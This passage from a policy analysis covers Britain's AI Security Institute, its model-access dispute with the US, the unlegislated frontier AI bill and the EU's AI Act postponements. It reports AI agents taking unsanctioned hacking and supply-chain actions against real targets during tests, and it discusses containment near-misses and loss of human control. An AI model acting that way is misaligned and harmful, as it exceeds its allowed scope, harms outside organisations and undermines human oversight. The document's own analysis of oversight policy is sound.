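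Those tests measure what a bad person could do with a model. A later evaluation covered what a model would do without being told to, and it is a better guide to whether the institute still works on safety in the older sense. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with software that the target relies on. The simulations don't show how often Astra would do this in real use. But the attacks were unsanctioned, so the danger came from the model itself and not from a criminal or a hostile state using it.

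A government that tests dangerous models takes on some of the danger, which supporters of government testing seldom mention. The institute learned this from its own mistakes. Between late July and late September 2026, it disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during the incident, and titled it an investigation of "alignment failures". It also changed the security of its test systems and said that more work remained.

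### Staff and money

The available figures show that the institute has grown. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had taken on 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May 2024 it had more than 30. The Star reported that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The last figure includes all staff, not only researchers, so the institute did not necessarily triple in size.

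UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* reported a £100 million investment in the taskforce that grew into the institute. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, put the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the British institute. Because the £100 million was a single investment and the $80 million is a yearly budget, comparing them can't establish whether the renaming brought in more money. The figures do show that Britain kept funding the work, and at a higher level than the United States.

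The institute began as part of DSIT, but the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

### Access by permission

The institute can easily get access to open-weight models because anyone can download their weights, but it needs the developer's consent to test closed models such as Claude or GPT. No law requires developers to give access, though several large companies have done so voluntarily since early 2024. In some cases, the institute's testers have also tested companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them.

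The public has only partial information about which developers give the institute early access to their models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done so with their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on such tests. But in June, when the answer reflected well on the institute, a minister told the House of Lords that it had been among only "a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

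Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September that year, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, an AISI director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

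Later in the month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (25 September).

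This was a request to let the United States test first, so calling it a ban goes too far. The British government never confirmed that the institute had lost access generally. It is also uncertain whether the request explains the missing Mythos model. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave the institute no explanation. The American argument had some force, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government computers, a government will want to repair its own before anyone else sees the model. But the same argument applies to British computers, and Britain had no comparable way to insist on testing first.

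The interruption was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together.

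A British law compelling access might not have prevented the interruption. It would have left OpenAI and Anthropic with conflicting instructions from Britain and the United States, where both companies are headquartered. Britain could threaten to keep an untested model off its market, but that would also deprive British users of it.

If Washington permanently denied the institute's testers access to closed models, they could still learn something from open-weight ones. In July 2026 the institute found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By testing open models, it could therefore learn roughly what closed models had been able to do half a year before. It would learn much less about how well the closed models' safeguards worked, and it would lose the chance to warn anyone before their release.

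### The directors' letter

AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that on the present course AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them". They called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. The letter was dated 29 November and published the next day, when Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs and said the world was close to a dangerous tipping point.

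The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes two of their reasons. The first is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The second is that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The research agenda of May 2025 made almost the same point, saying there was no known reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable AI from getting round its safeguards.

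The 2025 research is stronger evidence than the letter that the institute cared about loss of control throughout, because the institute planned and published it while ministers were mostly talking about growth and crime. The letter's warning was easy to give by November 2026, when AI agents had broken into outside systems, the institute had suffered an incident of its own, and the prime minister was receptive. It doesn't prove that the institute had cared about the subject all along. De Zoete and Burnikell were also not in charge when Kyle changed the name; the director at the end of 2025 was Adam Beaumont. Still, the research and the letter together make it very hard to argue that the new name ended work on safety.

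Burnham used the letter to support a different message from Kyle's. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on human control of AI, openness by developers, independent checks and keeping the technology away from "bad actors". Only the last is a security aim in the narrow sense. He also told the MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's welfare ministry, a few days earlier. The prime minister was still making the security argument, but he was also talking about safety again, and relying on the Security Institute to do it.

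### The four questions

Britain deliberately and publicly renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, but the effect is harder to measure. Some people never adopted the new name. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a news report carried by AJ Bell in September 2026, still used the old one. Yet a name reaches many more people than a research agenda does, including officials abroad deciding what to call their own institutes and developers judging how much Britain will ask of them. By changing the name, the government told those people that safety mattered less than before, regardless of what its scientists were doing.

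The renaming did not change frontier developers' duties, because they had none. The institute had no power to compel anyone in 2023 and has none now. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament's website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

The state's capacity to check developers grew in staff, methods and range of subjects. Its weak point is access, which depends on the companies and, as became clear in September 2026, on the American government. Parliament has also had some trouble scrutinising the institute. In a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away.

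The renaming itself did not reward developers for lighter safeguards, but the institute's voluntary testing system might, in a small way. After OpenAI let the institute test Astra, the institute publicly reported that the model attacks unauthorised targets more often than its predecessors. A developer that refuses such tests avoids that publicity, and may also avoid blame for refusing, since ministers won't list who takes part. Developers that cooperate learn about flaws in time to fix them, but this is most useful to companies that intend to do so. The Mythos 5.1 episode doesn't fit this pattern well. ITPro reported that the model had relaxed safeguards, but Anthropic let American organisations test it and offered it only to approved partners, which is also a safeguard. There is no evidence so far that any company has refused the institute access to hide a carelessly built model, though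 the government's silence about who takes part would make this hard for outsiders to discover.

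## Britain's promised law on frontier AI

Labour promised a law on frontier AI before it won the general election of July 2024, but as of 4 December 2026 the government had not introduced one. Without that law, the AI Security Institute can ask developers for access to their models but cannot require it.

### Retreat or return?

In July 2022, well before the Bletchley summit, a Conservative government published a policy paper on regulating AI. The paper was closer to a set of instructions for regulators than to the "new AI rulebook" Infosecurity Magazine called it. The government asked regulators to be context-specific, pro-innovation, coherent and proportionate. The communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and others would apply these principles in their own fields, under a ten-year plan to keep Britain an "AI superpower".

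The government kept this design in its white paper of March 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, existing regulators would write rules suited to how AI was used in their sectors. This works tolerably when a bank uses AI to approve loans, since banks already have a regulator. But no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model until someone uses it for a particular purpose, so the design works badly for companies that train such models.

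Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs that she saw no need for an AI-specific law. But in February 2024 her government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". Three months later, the Commons science committee advised whoever won the coming election to be ready to legislate, and to publish the criteria, such as a level of computing power or model performance, that would trigger a decision to do so.

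The Conservatives began to consider binding rules for frontier developers in early 2024, and Labour promised them to voters that summer. The turn to growth in 2025 was therefore a retreat from a commitment. In terms of statutes alone, it was a return to the policy of 2022, because Britain had not yet placed any legal duties on frontier developers.

Support for growth was compatible with support for a law. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises a report in which peers complained, a year before the AI Safety Institute was renamed, that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of safety. They called fears for human existence exaggerated and wanted more support for start-ups, but they also asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

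### The bill that never appeared

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the new Labour government promised only to seek suitable legislation for these developers, and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

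That November, Peter Kyle said the law would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and give the institute more independence from his department. This narrow plan would have mainly burdened developers that didn't already let the institute test their models.

In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Clifford saw Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries and advised ministers to keep it. Introducing the plan, Kyle wrote that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety", which suggests he thought Britain's work on safety was already done.

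The Guardian reported the first long delay the following month. Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 but no longer expected to do so before the summer, because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

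Ministers put the testing duties in the same bill as copyright, which artists and AI companies were fighting over bitterly, so the duties had to wait for a settlement. Passing one large bill instead of two small ones had some merit, since Parliament's time is limited, but a year later the copyright dispute was still unsettled. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, republished on the parliamentary proceedings website Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that the government was still kicking the copyright question "down the road". The same peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, as having called British AI policy "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

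The LabourList article attributed the missing bill to "competing priorities", a gentler explanation than a wish to please Washington. Both explanations can be true, because a government with many priorities will readily postpone a bill that its most important ally dislikes.

Ministers in this period spoke mostly about growth and helping companies. In a Commons debate in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would ensure that AI companies were "able to make their own products safe" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His example was a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. That duty carries criminal penalties, but it concerns models built for a crime and has little to do with general-purpose models that might become dangerous. A month later, Baroness Lloyd opened her reply to a Lords debate on superintelligence (AI that is more capable than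 people at most intellectual tasks) by citing its "transformative potential" for science, public services and the economy (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Narayan also objected to legislating in principle. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that "static forms of regulation" might not suit such fast-changing technology. He preferred to build expertise in the public sector and regulate quickly where things went wrong. This is a fair objection to a statute that lists forbidden capabilities, because the list would soon be out of date. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to let officials test new models, because that duty would apply to next year's models as well as this year's.

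### After the break-ins

The government had to explain itself again after the incidents of summer 2026. In August, Narayan said a law could follow if voluntary testing proved inadequate. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that in each incident operators had given an AI agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its environment, and left it alone for hours or days. The agents had then acted in ways nobody anticipated. He included the AI Security Institute's own incident as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

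Even so, he began the statement with economic growth, and he announced no frontier AI bill. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported later in September that British officials had told AI firms they expected full visibility over new models, and had threatened to legislate if the firms didn't provide it. Such a threat can work without a law if developers believe it, but two years of postponements had given them some reason to doubt it.

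Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for much more. It argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their models, although those businesses are often less able to find or prevent a fault. Most of its examples are everyday uses of AI, such as profiling prisoners, flagging workers for discipline and scanning faces in public. The AI Security Institute had by then dropped bias from its remit, which left discrimination, one of the committee's concerns, to other bodies.

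The bill proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights would nevertheless cover frontier developers too. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, asked for a single regulator and for protections covering "the entire AI supply chain", according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the bill would ban some uses, place few requirements on low-risk systems and place more on high-risk ones. The committee also found that no British regulator can test a model before its release, or block the release if the risk is unacceptable.

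The government missed its two-month deadline for replying. When they replied, ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a basis in law for the AI Security Institute, as the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported. They promised to keep the existing framework under review.

Sobel has also put forward a separate bill to ban superintelligence, which was scheduled for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. It has not become law, and backbenchers' bills rarely do without the government's help. The LabourList article proposed a similar ban, to be enforced by the AI Security Institute as regulator. Unlike a duty to submit models for testing, a ban requires agreement on what superintelligence is before anybody has built it.

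On 12 October the government announced further measures on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that none of them required developers to do anything.

### Ten gaps

The day after that announcement, the Commons business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds for what is unsafe and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

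On 18 November, the committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which names ten gaps in British safeguards. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so the criticism can't be dismissed as opposition politics. The table lists the gaps beside the committee's remedies. Its main source for the remedies is the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

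| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm | Ministers set the limits, using AISI's technical evidence |
| Access to models | Legal powers, and meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| Verification of safety claims | A regulator can require independent checks |
| Training, testing and use inside the company | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
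| Evidence before release | Mandatory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny |
| Incident reporting | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and remedies for those harmed |
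| Whistleblowers | Protected channels and better legal protection |

Most of these remedies would go into an AI Safety and Security Bill, which the committee wants in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator separate from AISI. Separating them makes sense because developers may speak more frankly to scientists who can't fine them, and the regulator can act on AISI's evidence instead of running the tests itself. But Britain would have to find skilled people for two bodies in a field where companies pay very well.

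The committee identifies three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models, disclosure of incidents, and action when the state's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Even if AISI had full access to a model and reported that it helps with attacks on hospitals, a developer that considered the risk acceptable could still release it.

The best argument against a legal power is that Britain already has unusually good access and might lose it by making demands. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said this special access was part of why the government wanted to stay close to the United States, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. But Britain briefly lost this access in September 2026 even though it had made no such demand. A law might not have prevented that interruption, but it would stop a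 developer from refusing access for its own reasons.

The committee wants reports of near misses as well as incidents. A near miss might be an agent that escapes its test environment but stops, or is stopped by an engineer, before it reaches anyone else's computer. Because no outsider is hurt and has reason to complain, the public learns of it only if the company discloses it. Yet a series of near misses at several companies may be the best available warning that a common containment method doesn't work.

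Voluntary reporting, like voluntary testing, penalises developers for being candid. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but a regulator would still need a way to discover the incidents that companies left out.

The committee proposes letting the regulator pause training or testing, block a release, and suspend a service already in use. It acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British order to pause training would therefore bind work done in Britain, but would not stop a company from training a model in Texas. An order to block or suspend a service could protect British customers from that model, but not from someone abroad using it to attack them.

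A regulator cannot effectively suspend a model once its developer has published the weights, because people can keep copies and run them on their own machines. It would have to act before release, which is why irreversible release is listed separately among the ten gaps. A power to stop deployment would therefore do very little to control open-weight models unless the regulator could also obtain safety evidence before release.

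The committee presents regulation as compatible with growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth, and argues that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. It also hopes Britain can export AI assurance services. These benefits are plausible but untested. The OECD figures estimate what widespread use of AI might add to the economy, but don't show whether regulation would increase that use.

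### A cyber law with a different target

The government does have one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would strengthen the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and careless ones would face larger fines, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

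These rules place the duty to report on the possible victim. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a water company, the water company would have to report a serious attack within a day. The developer would have records of what the agent did and perhaps why, but it would have no equivalent duty for training the model. If it also ran a data centre in Britain, it might have duties as the centre's operator.

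In May 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would change the bill to deal with the dangers that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. According to Westminster Brief, a minister replied that data centres were already within its scope and that the government would keep the matter under review. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether government services should come under the new rules. That may be sensible, since the department had just taken services offline, but like the coverage of data centres, the amendment concerns potential victims of attacks and would require nothing of frontier developers.

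### Burnham's four guardrails

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI was "largely peripheral" for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He admitted to MPs on 30 November that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, but by then he was "extremely relieved" that he had, LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports.

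He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and asked for international agreement on four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
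- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Two of these closely match gaps in incident reporting and independent verification that the business committee had named twelve days earlier. None of them gives a government the power to stop a release. Burnham said people must be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, but he did not say whether they would be the developer's own engineers or a regulator.

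So far, Downing Street says only that the prime minister "has asked" companies to be transparent and is offering them AISI's help with evaluation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the guardrails as "requiring developers to be transparent", which they do not yet do, though they might one day.

Part of Burnham's evidence also supports a different policy, that of improving cyber defences and restricting access to dangerous capabilities. He said the speed and nature of the attack on the DWP indicated the use of AI tools, and that there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not established who was responsible for the DWP attack, and the rise in reports may partly reflect victims' greater readiness to suspect AI. More importantly, criminals' use of AI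 tools is weak evidence on whether AI systems will escape human control. AISI's letter and the summer's incidents are much better evidence on that question.

### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham announced no domestic bill on frontier AI to go with the compact, so in practice he has put international agreement ahead of a British law.

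This order is defensible because the largest developers are foreign, a purely British rule might lead them to withhold models from British users, and a common standard would spare them conflicting requirements. Burnham told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it has close ties with the United States and the EU and also works with China.

The main difficulty is that the United States is in the G20. Hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. He would probably accept only a voluntary compact, like the declaration his government endorsed in Delhi. If the compact required independent checks, either the United States would have to change its position or the other members would have to go ahead without it.

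In September, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory testing before release. Britain could have joined them but had not signed when Burnham went to the UN. By November, his first guardrail resembled the declaration's call for human control, but he had not adopted its call for mandatory testing. Jones saw no reason why Britain couldn't sign and then try to persuade the Americans to join.

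Frontier models could also become better at hacking while Britain waits. In his September statement, Narayan cited AISI's finding that the length of the hacking tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued for the twelve months between Burnham's evidence and the Manchester summit, models would end up completing tasks about five times as long. The trend may not hold, and a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. Still, the business committee seems right that Britain should negotiate without letting the negotiations delay safeguards at home. Britain could draft a bill while it prepares for the summit, and it might argue for a duty on developers more convincingly if it had already imposed one.

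### The four questions

British ministers shifted their rhetoric towards growth in 2025 and back towards safety in the autumn of 2026, though they never stopped talking about growth. Burnham told reporters before his UN speech that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without further guardrails. The return to safety went beyond rhetoric, since the prime minister has taken charge of the subject and tied Britain's G20 presidency to it.

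The duties on frontier developers did not change. No British law requires them to submit a model for testing before release, report a dangerous incident in their own laboratories or hold back an unsafe system. They must still obey general law, which can have some effect. The CMA said Meta had made the terms of its AI agent, Muse, fairer to British consumers, and reminded companies that consumer law applies to AI products. The CMA could insist on honest marketing and fair contracts because it has had powers over them for years, but no regulator has comparable powers over a model's ability to attack a power station.

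The state is devoting more money and political attention to AI security, but its legal powers aren't growing. On top of an earlier £200 million, the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street's announcement doesn't break down the £500 million by purpose, so AISI's share is unclear.

The government never published the text of its promised bill, so nobody can calculate what a developer saved by its absence. This makes it harder than with a postponed statute to judge whether any developer gained by having lighter safeguards. The plan Kyle described would have put most of its burden on developers that refused tests, so they are the most likely to have benefited from the delay, though no British measure rewarded them for refusing.

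The lack of a common duty does put careful companies at a disadvantage. On the day Burnham gave his evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to WSOC-TV. Britain could not have required a competitor with the same problem to pause too, and that competitor could have used the six weeks to catch up.

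## The European Union postpones parts of its AI Act

Unlike Britain's unpublished bill, the duties that the European Union postponed were already law, so it is easier to say who was spared what.

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, whose providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must manage risks, check their data, document the systems and let people oversee them. Chatbots and tools that generate images, sound or text are subject to lighter disclosure rules, and most other AI is subject to almost no rules. Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

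The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk under two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and it mostly covers AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device or a lift. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I.

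### Who wanted a delay

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He called for far more investment and argued that the EU's many overlapping digital rules held back its young technology companies. In its economic programme of January 2025, which it presented as building on the report, the Commission promised to cut companies' administrative burden by a quarter. WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025) lists the same target as a goal behind the package that later amended the AI Act. The report did not ask the EU to postpone the high-risk duties, but Draghi did so in a speech a year later, saying that the EU should pause this stage until it understood the drawbacks better.

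In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault had led to the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on the text.

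The Commission adopted the work programme containing this announcement on 11 February, the day Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris summit. His speech is unlikely to have prompted the withdrawals, because officials need longer than a day to prepare such a list. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. People harmed by AI can still use a revised directive on defective products, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

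In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A Commission spokesperson answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed a shorter delay, for high-risk systems only.

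The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing a senior EU official, that the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This is evidence of contact, but not of what Washington obtained. Later that month Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower steel tariffs to softer European digital rules. The Commission had made its proposal five days earlier, so he can't have caused it, though he may have given lawmakers another reason to pass it.

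Late technical standards are the best-documented cause of the postponement. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company following one complies with the duty it covers, so the company doesn't have to work out alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of spring 2025. In the explanation of its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission blamed the late standards, missing guidance, and governments' failure to appoint national authorities on time.

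According to the same document, the Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring and summer of 2025, which also covered data and cybersecurity, and 513 to a later call for evidence on the whole digital package. It also surveyed small firms and held "a large number of bilateral meetings". Companies therefore had plenty of opportunity to influence the text, but these figures don't show who asked for which clause.

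The Commission had to address the August 2026 deadline because standards were late. But its plans to loosen the rules on staff training and extend small firms' privileges to larger ones were part of the simplification agenda that Draghi had encouraged. National leaders also supported that agenda, calling in October 2025 for clearer and more coherent digital rules, according to RPC's *The EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus’*.

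### From proposal to law

Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, the high-risk duties would wait until the Commission decided that enough standards or other guidance were available. They would then start six months later for Annex III and twelve months later for Annex I. If the Commission never made that decision, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) therefore described a delay of at most 16 months.

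The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the link to standards and made the proposal's two final dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when they have to be ready, which they wouldn't have known under the Commission's plan, but the duties can no longer start early. Under that plan, declaring the standards ready on 1 February 2027 would have brought the duties for hiring tools into effect on 1 August, four months sooner than the final law does.

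They also had to hurry, because the old duties would start on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment took effect first. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they separated the AI proposal from the rest of the digital package for this reason. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, observers expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the products in Annex I delayed it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the provisional agreement to 7 May, Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's adoption to 29 June. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

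The table compares the proposal with the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates in the first column are the original ones.

| | Commission's proposal | Change by Parliament and Council | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties (2 August 2026) | Six months after a decision that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Dropped the link to support | 2 December 2027 |
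| Annex I duties (2 August 2027) | Twelve months after such a decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Dropped the link and moved machinery to separate rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content (2 August 2026) | Six more months for systems already on the market | Cut the extra time to four months | 2 December 2026 for those systems, no delay for newer ones |
| AI literacy of staff (2 February 2025) | Replace companies' duty with official encouragement | Kept a duty on companies | Companies must support literacy but need not guarantee any level |
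| Registration of systems in Annex III areas that their providers consider not high-risk | Abolish | Kept it | A shorter entry in the EU database |
| Smaller firms | Extend some relief to "small mid-caps" | Minor changes | Simpler documents and lower maximum fines |
| AI Office | Supervise more systems, with powers for the Commission to define later | Wrote the powers into the law | Inspections, access to systems and fines |

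Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission on marking, literacy and registration. They also added a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. Registration matters when a provider claims that its hiring tool only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk, because without an entry in the database, outsiders might never learn of the claim.

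The lawmakers were more lenient on products. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead put matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit duties for other products where existing safety law gives equivalent protection. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the negotiating texts, has the paragraph explaining this power only in the column for the final deal, and not in Parliament's or the Council's opening position, so it probably emerged from the dispute over Annex I.

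The amendment weakened only one duty already in force, the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, leaves out this exception when it claims that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

The relief for small mid-caps applies to companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but employ fewer than 750 people. It includes a lower maximum fine. For most breaches of the Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Omnibus changes this to whichever is lower for small mid-caps. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are much too large to qualify.

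### A hiring tool under both timetables

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applications. Hiring is one of the uses in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk. Under the original timetable its provider would have had these duties from 2 August 2026:

- find and reduce the tool's risks throughout its life
- check the training data for errors and bias
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs
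- give employers instructions and a way for a person to oversee the tool
- reach suitable levels of accuracy and security
- run a quality management system, assess the tool against the Act and register it.

The provider does the assessment itself, since biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. The Omnibus delays all of these requirements for the provider by 16 months. It also gives employers 16 more months before they must assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it helps make decisions about them.

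Some duties remain. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. If the tool interviews applicants through a chatbot, its provider must make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. The provider still may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces, and data protection and discrimination law apply as before.

The lawmakers did not postpone a rejected job applicant's right to an explanation, which starts on 2 August 2026. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who tried to use the right before then might well fail.

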